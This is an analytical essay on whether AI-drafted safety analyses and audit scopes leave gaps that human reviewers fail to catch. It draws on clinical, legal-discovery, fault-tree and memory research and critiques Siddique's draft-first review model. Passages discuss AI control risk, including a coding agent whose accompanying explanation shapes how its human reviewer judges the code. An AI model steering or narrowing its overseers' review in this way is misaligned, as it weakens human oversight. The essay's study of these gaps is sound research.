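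*AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several trials of AI in diagnosis, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations did not remove the effect.

People also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some doctors had access to a language model and others had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors who took part, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access therefore got almost nothing from a model that was better at diagnosis than they were,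 either because they overruled it or because they didn't ask it the right questions.

Later trials were more favourable. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those who didn't, though they took longer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses. *AI Consilium* reports that the clinicians did better than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Doctors working with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

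When a reviewer rejects good advice by deleting a correct entry from a scope, she creates a gap. If the model had listed the bank's agent memory as a threat and the reviewer had never heard of this feature, she might delete the entry, believing that the model had made it up. The deletion would lower the draft's recall, but a count of her edits would include it as a correction.

### When the question is too narrow

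In all of these studies, the machine's output was meant to answer the doctor's question. A draft can also be incomplete because someone asked the model for too little. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each described a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, a life-threatening build-up of air around a lung.

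Shin gave each description to four models with different instructions. When told to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none ever mentioned it.

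Shin defines the inattentional gap as the rate at which a model reports a danger when asked an open question minus the rate when asked a narrow one. It counts only cases in which the open question led the model to report the danger, which excludes dangers the model could not have reported at all.

When told to report nothing else, the models seem to have simply followed instructions, so the zeros are unsurprising. But a request for a detailed work-up doesn't rule out mentioning a collapsing lung, and a good radiologist would be expected to mention it. Shin answers the objection that the models only did as they were told by saying that people fail in the same way for the same reason. In one study that the paper cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity in the eye when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

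Newer and larger models were not reliably better. On 24 of the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the urgent finding in 83% to 96% of cases despite the narrow instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9%. GPT-5 never reported it, although its result for the ordinary work-up is based on only nine usable cases. Shin ran these tests in June 2026, built the descriptions from templates and had language models score most of the answers, so the exact rates may not apply to other models or to real scans.

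The incomplete answers looked fine, which makes them hard for a reviewer to catch. Across the four original models, 91% of the answers to the ordinary request contained the nodule work-up that Shin had asked for. A doctor who read only the answer would see a competent nodule work-up and no sign that the patient was in danger.

A second model easily recovered the missing findings from the original scan descriptions. Shin gave it those descriptions along with 24 narrow reports by GPT-4o mini, each of which had omitted the urgent finding, and told it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It restored all 24. On 24 similar cases with no urgent finding, it raised three false alerts but did not invent an emergency in any of them.

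Fox and colleagues had much less success with consultation notes. Their most sensitive method, in which a model lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note, flagged 36.9% of the notes with a planted omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Shin's second model had to find one glaring emergency in a short text, while Fox's had to find a single missing fact from a whole consultation, and some of those facts were minor or still appeared elsewhere in the note. A threat missing from an audit scope could resemble either case, so Shin's perfect score is a poor predictor of how well a model would review scopes.

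Both methods depend on giving the reviewer the source material as well as the draft. Suppose someone at the bank had asked the model to list the ways a customer could trick the agent into paying a refund. All 40 threats could be correct, but the list would omit the contractors and the agent's memory because neither has much to do with that question. A reviewer who sees only the list can't tell whether the model assessed the agent's memory and ruled it out or never assessed it.

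If she also has the request and the system description, she can see how narrow the request was and make a broader one. If the description mentions that the agent keeps notes between sessions, a second pass has a fair chance of identifying that as a threat. But if nobody wrote down that contractors read the chat logs, a second model has no way to learn this, however openly she words the request.

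## What document reviewers missed and how their field counts it

Lawyers who search documents for a court case face a similar problem, but they can estimate how much they missed. In a large lawsuit, each side has to search its own emails and files and hand over whatever is relevant. There may be hundreds of thousands of documents, so lawyers often use software to sort them and read only some. The unread documents still exist, so someone can sample them to estimate how many were relevant.

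### How the software sorts documents

EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), which more than 50 practitioners helped to write, describe the usual steps. Lawyers first decide which documents to load, often by choosing certain people's mailboxes and a date range. Most of the software works on text, so someone has to handle recordings and images separately. A person who knows the case then labels the first examples as relevant or not. That person may find the examples with a keyword search, get them from the client, draw them at random or write them.

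The software learns from these labels which combinations of words tend to appear in relevant documents, then scores the unlabeled documents. It picks more documents for the person to label and updates the scores. Some programs pick the documents whose relevance is least certain, and others pick the highest-scoring ones. The lawyers stop when the predictions seem accurate enough or when they have found a reasonable share of the relevant documents. They may check the documents predicted to be relevant before handing them over, but they typically don't read the rest.

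Suppose customers sue the bank over leaked card numbers. The bank's lawyers search for emails containing "fraud" or "breach" and use the results as the software's first examples. Most of these emails come from the fraud team, so the software learns what the fraud team's emails look like. In another email, a contractor asks a colleague to stop pasting chat transcripts into a spreadsheet. This email contains neither word and gets a low score.

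If the software always picks the highest-scoring documents, the lawyers will see more of the fraud team's emails, and labelling them will strengthen the pattern. Eventually those emails run out and nearly everything the software picks is irrelevant. EDRM/Duke Law lists this as one indicator that a review is complete. But the same thing would happen if the software had run out of only the kind of document it had learned to recognise.

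A narrow start doesn't always do this much harm, because later labels can correct it. The first examples matter more when relevant documents are rare and the software picks only the highest-scoring ones. Random examples help, since some may come from outside the fraud team. But no choice of examples will help if the lawyers never loaded the contractor's mailbox.

### What lawyers thought they had found

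Before this kind of software was common, lawyers searched by keyword. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how well that worked for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, and the search program was IBM's STAIRS.

The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and a search ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied.

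Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. They took random samples from the parts of the remaining collection where relevant documents seemed most likely, and the lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests they measured, average recall was 20%. The best search found 79% of the relevant documents and the worst found 3%. These figures are upper limits, because they did not sample the whole collection.

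The lawyers were astonished. They had seen only the documents that the searches found, and on average 79% of those were relevant. This share is called precision, and it can be high even when recall is very low. The bank's list of threats also has high precision. Of its 40 entries, 36 belong there, so a reviewer reading down the list will mostly see sensible ones. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers had accepted high-precision searches more readily. The searches accepted without revision had somewhat higher precision, at 85%, but the difference could have been due to chance.

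The searches failed mainly because people described the same thing in different words. One request concerned an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with relevant names. Critics of what had happened called it an accident, but those involved were more likely to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there.

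Another search used the phrase "trap correction". Blair and Maron found that other documents called the same thing the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They searched for more such terms for over 40 hours and stopped because they ran out of time. Salton (1986), discussing the study, listed ways to broaden a search, including adding synonyms and related terms. But STAIRS users had to supply the synonyms themselves, so they still had to think of phrases like "unfortunate situation".

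Adding search words to shorten a long list of results made searches miss even more relevant documents. A five-word search finds a document only if the searcher thinks of all five words and the document contains all five. If each of these ten events independently has a 70% chance of happening, the search finds 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the relevant documents.

Even lawyers who knew the case well missed most of the relevant documents. For five of the requests, Blair and Maron had the lawyers do the searching themselves. Their average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers attribute the lawyers' low recall to people being much better at recognising important information than recalling it unprompted. When the lawyers saw a missed document, they knew at once that it mattered. The bank's reviewer might likewise agree immediately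 that the contractors are a threat if someone mentioned them.

This was one lawsuit with two lawyers and a search program from the 1980s, so the 20% doesn't predict the results of other kinds of review. The gap between what the lawyers believed and the actual result is more relevant to audits. They were experienced and could keep searching until they were satisfied, but their written approval was wrong by a wide margin.

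### Software, people and disagreement about relevance

In 2011, Grossman and Cormack published a comparison of assisted review with exhaustive manual review in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*. An expert witness later cited it in the Irish High Court for its conclusion that assisted review can have higher recall and precision than manual review. The paper's data came from searches of 569,034 emails. The most precise assisted search had a precision of 88% and a recall of 69%, and the least precise had a precision of 67% and a recall of 87%. These searches helped to establish assisted review but still missed many relevant documents, and the manual review they were compared with was also imperfect.

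In 2026, Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared two products from the same company on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry, and reported 88% recall for a generative AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the comparison unfair. The older tool's selections counted only if junior contract lawyers had also marked them relevant, while the AI tool's selections counted without any human check.

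Cormack and Grossman then treated both tools the same way, first ignoring the contract lawyers' decisions and then applying them to both.

| Who made the final decision | Recall, generative AI tool | Recall, older tool |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 88% | 97% |
| Contract lawyers, from the software's selection | 60% | 64% |

The older tool's 97% is less impressive because the tool had put forward about three quarters of the collection. The second row matters more for audits. The contract lawyers' review removed about a third of the relevant documents that each tool had found. If the bank's reviewer deleted valid threats at that rate, her final list would be much less complete than the draft.

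However, "relevant" here means relevant in the opinion of one senior expert, who read a random sample of 1,000 documents. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the contract lawyers accepted. Cormack and Grossman stress that neither side was necessarily unreasonable. In an earlier study they cite, an expert who judged the same documents twice did not fully agree with himself.

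The sample also contained only 73 relevant documents, so the AI tool's true recall could plausibly have been anywhere from 78% to 94%. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake in the result, because they developed some of the older methods they defend in the paper. But their main point doesn't depend on which tool is better. Recall can be measured only after someone has decided what counts as relevant, and two people auditing the bank might disagree about whether its contractors belong in the audit.

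Results also vary from one collection of papers to another. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examined language models that screened research papers for systematic reviews, which are supposed to cover all the relevant studies on a question. In 46 of 54 tests, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers. The share missed ranged from 14% to 100%, and no model did well on every collection. Today's best models would probably do better, since at least one of the models examined was very small by current standards. But a good result on one collection is still weak evidence that the same tool will work on another.

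### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers can check a particular review by testing the documents it discarded. Grossman and Cormack note that lawyers who use search terms presume the excluded documents, called the null set, are not relevant. An **elusion test** checks that presumption. Someone draws a random sample from the discarded documents, reads it and counts the relevant ones that eluded the search.

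Suppose a review found 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 others. A lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and finds that 15 of them, or 1%, are relevant. If the same is true of the whole pile, the review missed about 1,000 relevant documents. There were then about 5,000 in total, and the review found 4,000 of them, so recall was 80%. In general:

recall = found ÷ (found + discarded × share of the sample that is relevant)

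The sample's share of relevant documents could differ from the true share by chance. With 15 relevant documents out of 1,500, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%. That means between 560 and 1,640 missed documents, and recall between about 88% and 71%. A lawyer who had promised to find 75% of the relevant documents couldn't be sure of having done it. Reading four times as many documents, 6,000, and finding 60 relevant ones would narrow the range for recall to about 76% to 84%.

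The 1% alone is weak evidence of how well the search went. Here is the same test result after three reviews that found different numbers of relevant documents.

| Relevant documents found | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 20% |

In the last row, 99% of the discarded documents are irrelevant, yet the search did no better than the average one in Blair and Maron's study. Even finding no relevant documents in the sample of 1,500 wouldn't prove that the review was complete, because the discarded pile could still contain up to about 200 relevant documents, at 95% confidence.

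The Future Society & IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) covers the size of this sample in a separate section from its advice on other samples. The test can also affect which documents a party must produce. In a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL, the two sides disagreed about elusion testing. Favro addressed the dispute in *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* as special master, a person the court appoints to handle particular issues. He had the power to decide which further documents, if any, Deal Genius should produce from its discarded pile after the test.

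An elusion test counts every document equally, although one of the 15 could decide the case. The result also depends on who reads the sample. A lawyer who knows that the software rejected these documents may expect to find nothing, which is a good reason to hide their origin, as Blair and Maron did. And if the reader shares the narrow idea of relevance that shaped the first examples, they could see the contractor's email about the spreadsheet in the sample and reject it, as the software did.

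### When a correction takes effort

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures from company reports. The experiment tested three things that might affect whether workers bothered to correct the errors they found.

The researchers varied three factors at random. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to type the right ones. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven figures, four of which were wrong.

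Participants who had to type the right value corrected fewer errors but also raised fewer false objections. They were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra work apparently made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the objection was justified.

An accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a safety audit shouldn't. If the bank's reviewer questions a real threat, an engineer loses a few minutes, but if she lets a fault through, the audit may never test for the danger. A reviewer who notices a gap also always has to type, like the participants who had to type their corrections. She can strike out the line about closing accounts with one keystroke, but to add the contractors she has to write down who they are, what they can see and how they could misuse it. Beck and colleagues suggest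 having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

The bonus made no meaningful difference, and people who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching later errors. People also rejected good suggestions they didn't understand. One figure, from a BlackBerry report, was correct, but participants could recognise this only if they knew about two different ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% got it right.

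Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether it matters that a suggestion comes from an AI. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and said the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. They also listed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others.

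When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had set the harsh one, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou as saying that people read an AI's strictness "as competence". The teachers' ratings of the grader fit that explanation, but the teachers rated it after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying those marks. Either way, the bank can't assume that labelling a draft as AI-written will make its reviewer more careful.

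Checks of this kind also fail outside experiments. In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the computer system used to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department had commissioned the review from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

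In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its team had used a language model, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Rudge could find these errors because they were on the page and he knew the field. They were all wrong entries, and correcting them did not show whether the report had also left something out.

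### Why an audit scope has no discarded pile

An elusion test needs a collection that existed before the search began. The bank's model wrote 40 threats rather than selecting them from 100,000 possible ones, and the contractors were never among the candidates.

The bank could have a model generate 1,000 possible threats and choose the best 40, then sample the other 960. That would reasonably test how well the model chose, but it wouldn't reveal threats the model never generated, just as an elusion test can't find an email in a mailbox the lawyers never loaded. To estimate how many threats are missing from the full list, the bank needs a method that doesn't depend on sampling discarded threats.

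## How a ready-made list of hazards narrows the search for others

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment that tested how reliably people judge how much a list of hazards leaves out. They took a chart of the reasons a car might not start, removed large parts of it, and asked people how many failures the remaining parts did not cover.

### A fault tree with branches missing

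The chart was a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The full version had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Smaller branches gave details, such as loose or corroded battery terminals. Another heading covered all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading.

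One group of students saw the full tree, and two groups each saw it with three of the six branches removed. All the students read in the instructions that the main headings probably did not cover every possibility. Students who noticed the missing branches should therefore have moved those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the average estimates in *Facts vs. Fears*.

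| Failures out of 100 | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
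| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" if students had allowed fully for the missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the second column of figures, the missing branches and the original "other" category should have added up to about 47 failures, but students put only 14 under "all other problems". They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43. A reviewer who reacted to the bank's draft in the same way would give too little weight to the threats it omits and too much to the 40 it lists.

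A follow-up study found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. If this carries over to audits, an incomplete threat list could make the bank's agent look safer.

The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen of them saw the full tree, and 16 saw the version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group should have put 44 failures under "all other problems" but put 22. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people.

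Expertise seems to help somewhat. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors, though they still did not adjust fully. The bank should therefore prefer a reviewer who knows its systems well, but it should not expect her to sense how much is missing.

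Why people make this mistake is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible explanations. The first is availability, where people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause they can't see comes to mind less easily. The second is ambiguity, where they may file a missing cause under a heading that is still there, for example by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. The third is credibility, where they may assume that whoever drew the chart included everything important. People may also spread 100 failures fairly evenly over whatever headings they see.

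These explanations affect a scope differently. If the trouble is ambiguity, the reviewer may have thought of the contractors and believe that the entry on "unauthorised access to customer data" covers them, while the testers who read it may think only of hackers. If the trouble is availability, she hasn't thought of the contractors at all.

The students in the experiment estimated how much was missing but were not asked to name it. A student who gave "all other problems" too small a share might still have thought of the ignition if asked for more causes. But the students had a heading that reminded them of other causes and an instruction to put a number beside it. The bank's list ends after the fortieth threat, with no such heading or instruction.

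### Recalling the rest of a list

Reading part of a list can also make the rest harder to remember. Slamecka showed this in 1968 by having people learn lists of words and then giving some of them half of the words as hints. Those people recalled fewer of the other words than people who received no hints. Psychologists call this part-list cuing impairment. One explanation is that the hints compete with the missing words as a person searches their memory.

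*Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 109 samples with 5,605 participants. In experiments that compared people who had hints with people who didn't, the hints reduced recall of the remaining words by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. This means the average person with hints recalls fewer of those words than about 71% of people without hints. In experiments that tested the same people both ways, the average reduction was 0.45. That average fell to 0.39 when the researchers added unpublished work, which suggests that journals favoured the larger effects.

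Neither the number of hints nor the time allowed for recall made a significant difference. So if the effect applies to the bank's reviewer, a shorter draft or a longer deadline would not obviously help her.

There are good reasons to doubt that the laboratory finding fully applies to the reviewer. The participants had usually learned the words a few minutes earlier, whereas the reviewer would have learned about the contractors over months or years at the bank. Pepe and colleagues found that hints impair recall less as the delay between learning and recall grows. After half an hour or more, hints sometimes even help, perhaps because they remind the person of the setting in which they learned the list.

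Experiments on general knowledge have given mixed results. In one study, giving people the names of some US states did not significantly affect how many of the others they could recall, but in another it reduced the number. A third study tested several topics, including planets, Pixar films and signs of the zodiac, and found that hints hurt recall on some topics and helped on others.

Some of this work also suggests that hints interfere only with items in their own category. The bank's 40 threats mostly concern what customers and fraudsters might do. Reading them might make it harder to think of another trick a customer could play, but not affect whether the reviewer remembers the contractors.

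A hint can even help at the right moment. Cornell et al. (2024), in *Improving Memory Search Through Model-Based Cue Selection*, asked 195 young adults to recall as many words from a list as they could and let them request a hint when they got stuck. A computer model of memory predicted which of the remaining words would help them recall the most others. People given the model's best hint recalled significantly more additional words than those given its worst. The best hints tended to come from a part of the list the person had not yet searched, where several of the missing words were close together.

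In earlier experiments, randomly chosen hints did not help people who were stuck. Nobody chose the entries in an AI-written threat list to remind this reviewer of what she had forgotten, although they are not random either. If she had already made her own list and run out of ideas, an entry about "staff who handle support tickets" could well remind her of the contractors, but an entry about a thirty-first kind of refund fraud probably wouldn't.

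### How complete AI-written hazard analyses are

How much a reviewer needs to add depends on how much the model left out. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several tests of AI-written hazard analyses, the earliest of which used models that are long out of date. Diemert and Weber found in 2023 that 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 list ways a system's commands could become unsafe, and about half of its entries needed an expert's correction.

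In 2025, Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on HAZOP, a method from the process industries in which analysts ask how each part of a plant could depart from its intended operation. Between 19% and 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. Collier and colleagues (2025) found that models performed adequately at listing possible hazards but did poorly at quantifying the risks. *From hallucinations to hazards*, a 2026 benchmark that Siddique cites, found that results varied significantly by hazard category.

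The percentages mostly measure precision, which doesn't determine recall. The lawyers' keyword searches had high precision but low recall. A model could also produce 100 entries, 37 of them valid, and still cover every important hazard.

Siddique argues that recall can't be measured in hazard analysis because there is no complete list of hazards to measure it against. Some failures become known only through accidents, often years after the design is finished. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system. Even the seriousness of a hazard depends on the setting. An unexpected robot arm movement may matter little in a supervised factory but be critical in the home of someone with dementia.

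*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written hazard analysis for cars, includes a case in which the model named the right danger but left out some of the detail an expert had given. A car was travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a slower car. The expert wrote that the car might unexpectedly produce drive force on a downhill road and hit the car 33 metres in front. The model wrote that the car might unexpectedly accelerate on a straight road and hit the car ahead.

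The slope and the distance affect whether a driver could prevent the collision, so leaving them out can change the risk rating. The scenario as printed gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope. If the model was given only that text, it left out the distance but had no information about the slope. The expert may have added the slope from experience. A count of missing entries would not include this kind of gap, because the entry is present and otherwise looks correct.

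Models also differ in thoroughness. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from five companies on systems-theoretic process analysis, the method that Mylius recommends for AI systems. Thoroughness, averaged over three hardware systems, varied more than threefold between companies. Reviewers who know only that "an AI" drafted the bank's list of threats can therefore tell little about how complete it is, and even the most thorough company's models could have missed things.

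The paper also describes a tool that uses a model to carry out the method. It reports that the tool, when analysing itself with Claude Opus 4.8, identified 13 losses and 15 hazards. The tool then examined 156 ways a command could become unsafe, linked each to a hazard, and gave each a rule, a way to check the rule and somebody responsible for enforcing it.

All of these checks came out at 100% because, according to the paper, the software creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error, then derives a rule from each slot that applies. This usefully guarantees that the analyst hasn't skipped a step, but it can't reveal a controller that nobody put in the diagram. If the bank's diagram shows only customers, the agent and the refund system, the software won't create a slot for contractors, and the coverage table will still show 100%.

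Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, were more open than most about how using a model might have affected their analysis. They examined how an AI company could lose control of a coding agent it uses internally. One model proposed ways each unsafe command could arise, and a separate instance sorted the proposals into types. A model also suggested patterns in which small, ordinary variations in people's work could combine to create a danger.

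The researchers reviewed the output themselves, but they still warn that AI assistance "can skew which scenarios and patterns get considered" and ask readers to treat the results as candidates, not as a complete list. They also note that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly have found different hazards. Learning what the model's help displaced would require comparing their list with one made by a similar team without that help.

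Carlucci and colleagues describe a pattern very close to the bank's problem. A coding agent submits its changes together with an explanation, and the human reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code. The reviewer then checks whether the code does what the agent says, instead of judging it independently. They argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would do this. They inferred the pattern from public documents, so it remains a hypothesis.

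### Siddique's model of draft-first review

Siddique expresses the same concern mathematically. The paper's central idea is the "competence shadow", in which the AI's draft narrows the reviewer's own thinking. Siddique attributes this effect to four mechanisms.

The categories in the draft frame the reviewer's search for hazards. In the paper's example, a company is building a robot to care for elderly people at home. The AI organises its list of hazards around mechanical failures and collisions. The engineer reviewing it finds more of both, but doesn't think about how someone with dementia might respond to the robot.

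The draft also changes how the reviewer spends her effort. She can see her progress as she checks 40 entries and knows when she has finished, while a search for missing hazards has no clear end and may find nothing. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking.

A reviewer who thinks of a hazard that the AI missed may doubt herself and leave it out. Layton's pilots did something somewhat similar when they worked out a better route and then went back to the computer's. Managers who see a draft appear within minutes may also shorten the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24.

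For one reviewer who starts from a draft, the model gives:

Q = qAI + (1 − qAI) × a × g × qh

- Q is the share of all safety-critical issues in the final analysis, in other words its recall.
- qAI is the share that the AI finds.
- qh is the share that the person would find working alone with enough time.
- a is the share of that ability that survives framing, checking and self-doubt.
- g is the share of the normal working time that is left.

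The AI finds a fraction qAI of the issues, and the formula assumes the reviewer keeps all of them, which leaves 1 − qAI for her to find. Alone and unhurried, she would find a fraction qh of these, but a and g reduce it. Siddique sets qAI at 0.65 and qh at 0.85, so the reviewer is considerably better than the AI. Multiplying 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for the effort left for searching and 0.7 for self-doubt gives a = 0.168. With g at 0.6, the total fraction found is Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or 0.68.

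Working alone, the reviewer would have found 85% of the issues, but she and the AI together find 68%. The next table shows how the mechanisms, applied one after another, produce this result.

| Mechanisms applied | Share of the AI's omissions the reviewer finds | Share of all issues in the final analysis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 95% |
| Framing | 68% | 89% |
| Framing and checking | 20% | 72% |
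| Framing, checking and self-doubt | 14% | 70% |
| All four | 9% | 68% |

Most of the loss comes from the assumption about checking, which is that a reviewer who spends 30% of her effort on searching finds 30% of what she would have found with a full search. But people often think of the easiest items first, so the first 30% of effort might produce well over 30% of the discoveries.

The paper compares draft-first review with three alternatives. The result is 0.88 when the person lists hazards independently, 0.84 when the AI handles only supporting work such as formatting and cross-references to standards, and 0.90 when the person makes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing. Siddique concludes that the order of work matters more than the quality of the tool, and that draft-first review is likely to make most safety analyses worse today.

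### Where the numbers come from

Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. Siddique chose them to illustrate a moderate shadow and to be consistent with research on automation bias, and calls for experiments to replace them. The results of 0.68 and 0.90 therefore follow from assumptions and are not findings about reviewers.

The most important assumption is that the person is better than the AI. In the formula, the final analysis always contains everything the AI found, so Q never falls below qAI. If the person would find only half of the issues alone, draft-first review gives 0.67 even with the full shadow, so she is better off with the draft. Given how little the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study found, a lone analyst who finds 85% of all hazards may be rare.

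One of the paper's results does not follow from its own formula. Siddique states that draft-first review breaks even with the lone person when the AI finds 74% of the issues. With the paper's values, the formula gives 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or 0.76, which is well short of the lone person's 0.85. The correct break-even point is about 0.84, so a minimum standard of 0.74 for a drafting tool would be too low in this model.

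Other choices bias the comparison the opposite way, in favor of independent listing. The 0.88 for independent listing comes from three people and an AI, while the 0.68 for draft-first review comes from one person and an AI. Three reviewers who all start from the draft would reach about 0.73, so the two extra people explain part of the original gap, though the remaining gap is still large.

The calculation also cuts the working time to 60% for draft-first review but not for the others, although Siddique writes that time pressure can affect independent listing and the person-first order too. Here are the results of the same formulas with one person in every row and equal time for each order.

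| Order of work | Siddique's figure | One person, full time | One person, 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft first | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent lists, merged | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| AI does supporting work only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Person first, then AI | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

With full time, draft-first review still comes last. With 60% of the time, it does about as well as the person-first order, and far better than a person with no help finding hazards. Siddique could plausibly reply that the draft causes managers to cut the time, but a manager who knows that the AI will look for gaps afterwards has the same reason to cut it. On these assumptions, a bank that changed the order of work but halved the reviewer's hours would gain very little.

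The formula for independent listing also has a flaw. One person and an AI score 0.84 in the table, although the person alone scores 0.85. Merging two lists can lose an issue only if the analyst deletes it, and the formula doesn't include deletions. The score is lower because Siddique applies a penalty for blind spots that everyone shares to independent listing, but not to the lone person or to the other orders. Independent listing therefore probably compares better than the table shows.

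Siddique's values imply that a reviewer keeps about 10% of her ability to find what the AI missed (0.168 × 0.6). Earlier experiments, which are only a rough check on this figure, found smaller losses. Compared with people who worked unaided, clinicians who saw suggestions in Levy's study kept about 78% of theirs, and students who had the aid in Skitka's study kept about 61%.

With Siddique's other values, the reviewer needs to keep about 67% for draft-first review to match the lone person's 0.85. The clinicians' 78% would give 0.88, slightly above that, and the students' 61% would give 0.83, slightly below. Both are far better than 0.68.

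The best available measurements don't support a loss of 90%, and they don't establish whether a typical reviewer would do better or worse with a draft. They also don't show that drafts are nearly harmless in audits, because the clinicians and students had the easier task of looking for things already on the screen, and Levy's comparison group was tiny.

Siddique also cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. As the paper describes it, AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks outside the AI's abilities. Siddique takes this as direct evidence that how people and AI work together decides whether AI helps. The result is good evidence that assistance can hurt on such tasks, but it doesn't show that having the person go first would have prevented the harm.

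Only the model's account of where the losses could come from holds up. The fault-tree results support some form of framing, and Layton's pilots searched more narrowly and had less confidence in their own ideas. The claim about shortened schedules rests on Siddique's reasoning about managers. The model multiplies these effects, which assumes that they don't overlap, but none of the evidence shows how they combine. A reviewer who has accepted the draft's categories has fewer ideas of her own to doubt, so the model may count part of the loss twice.

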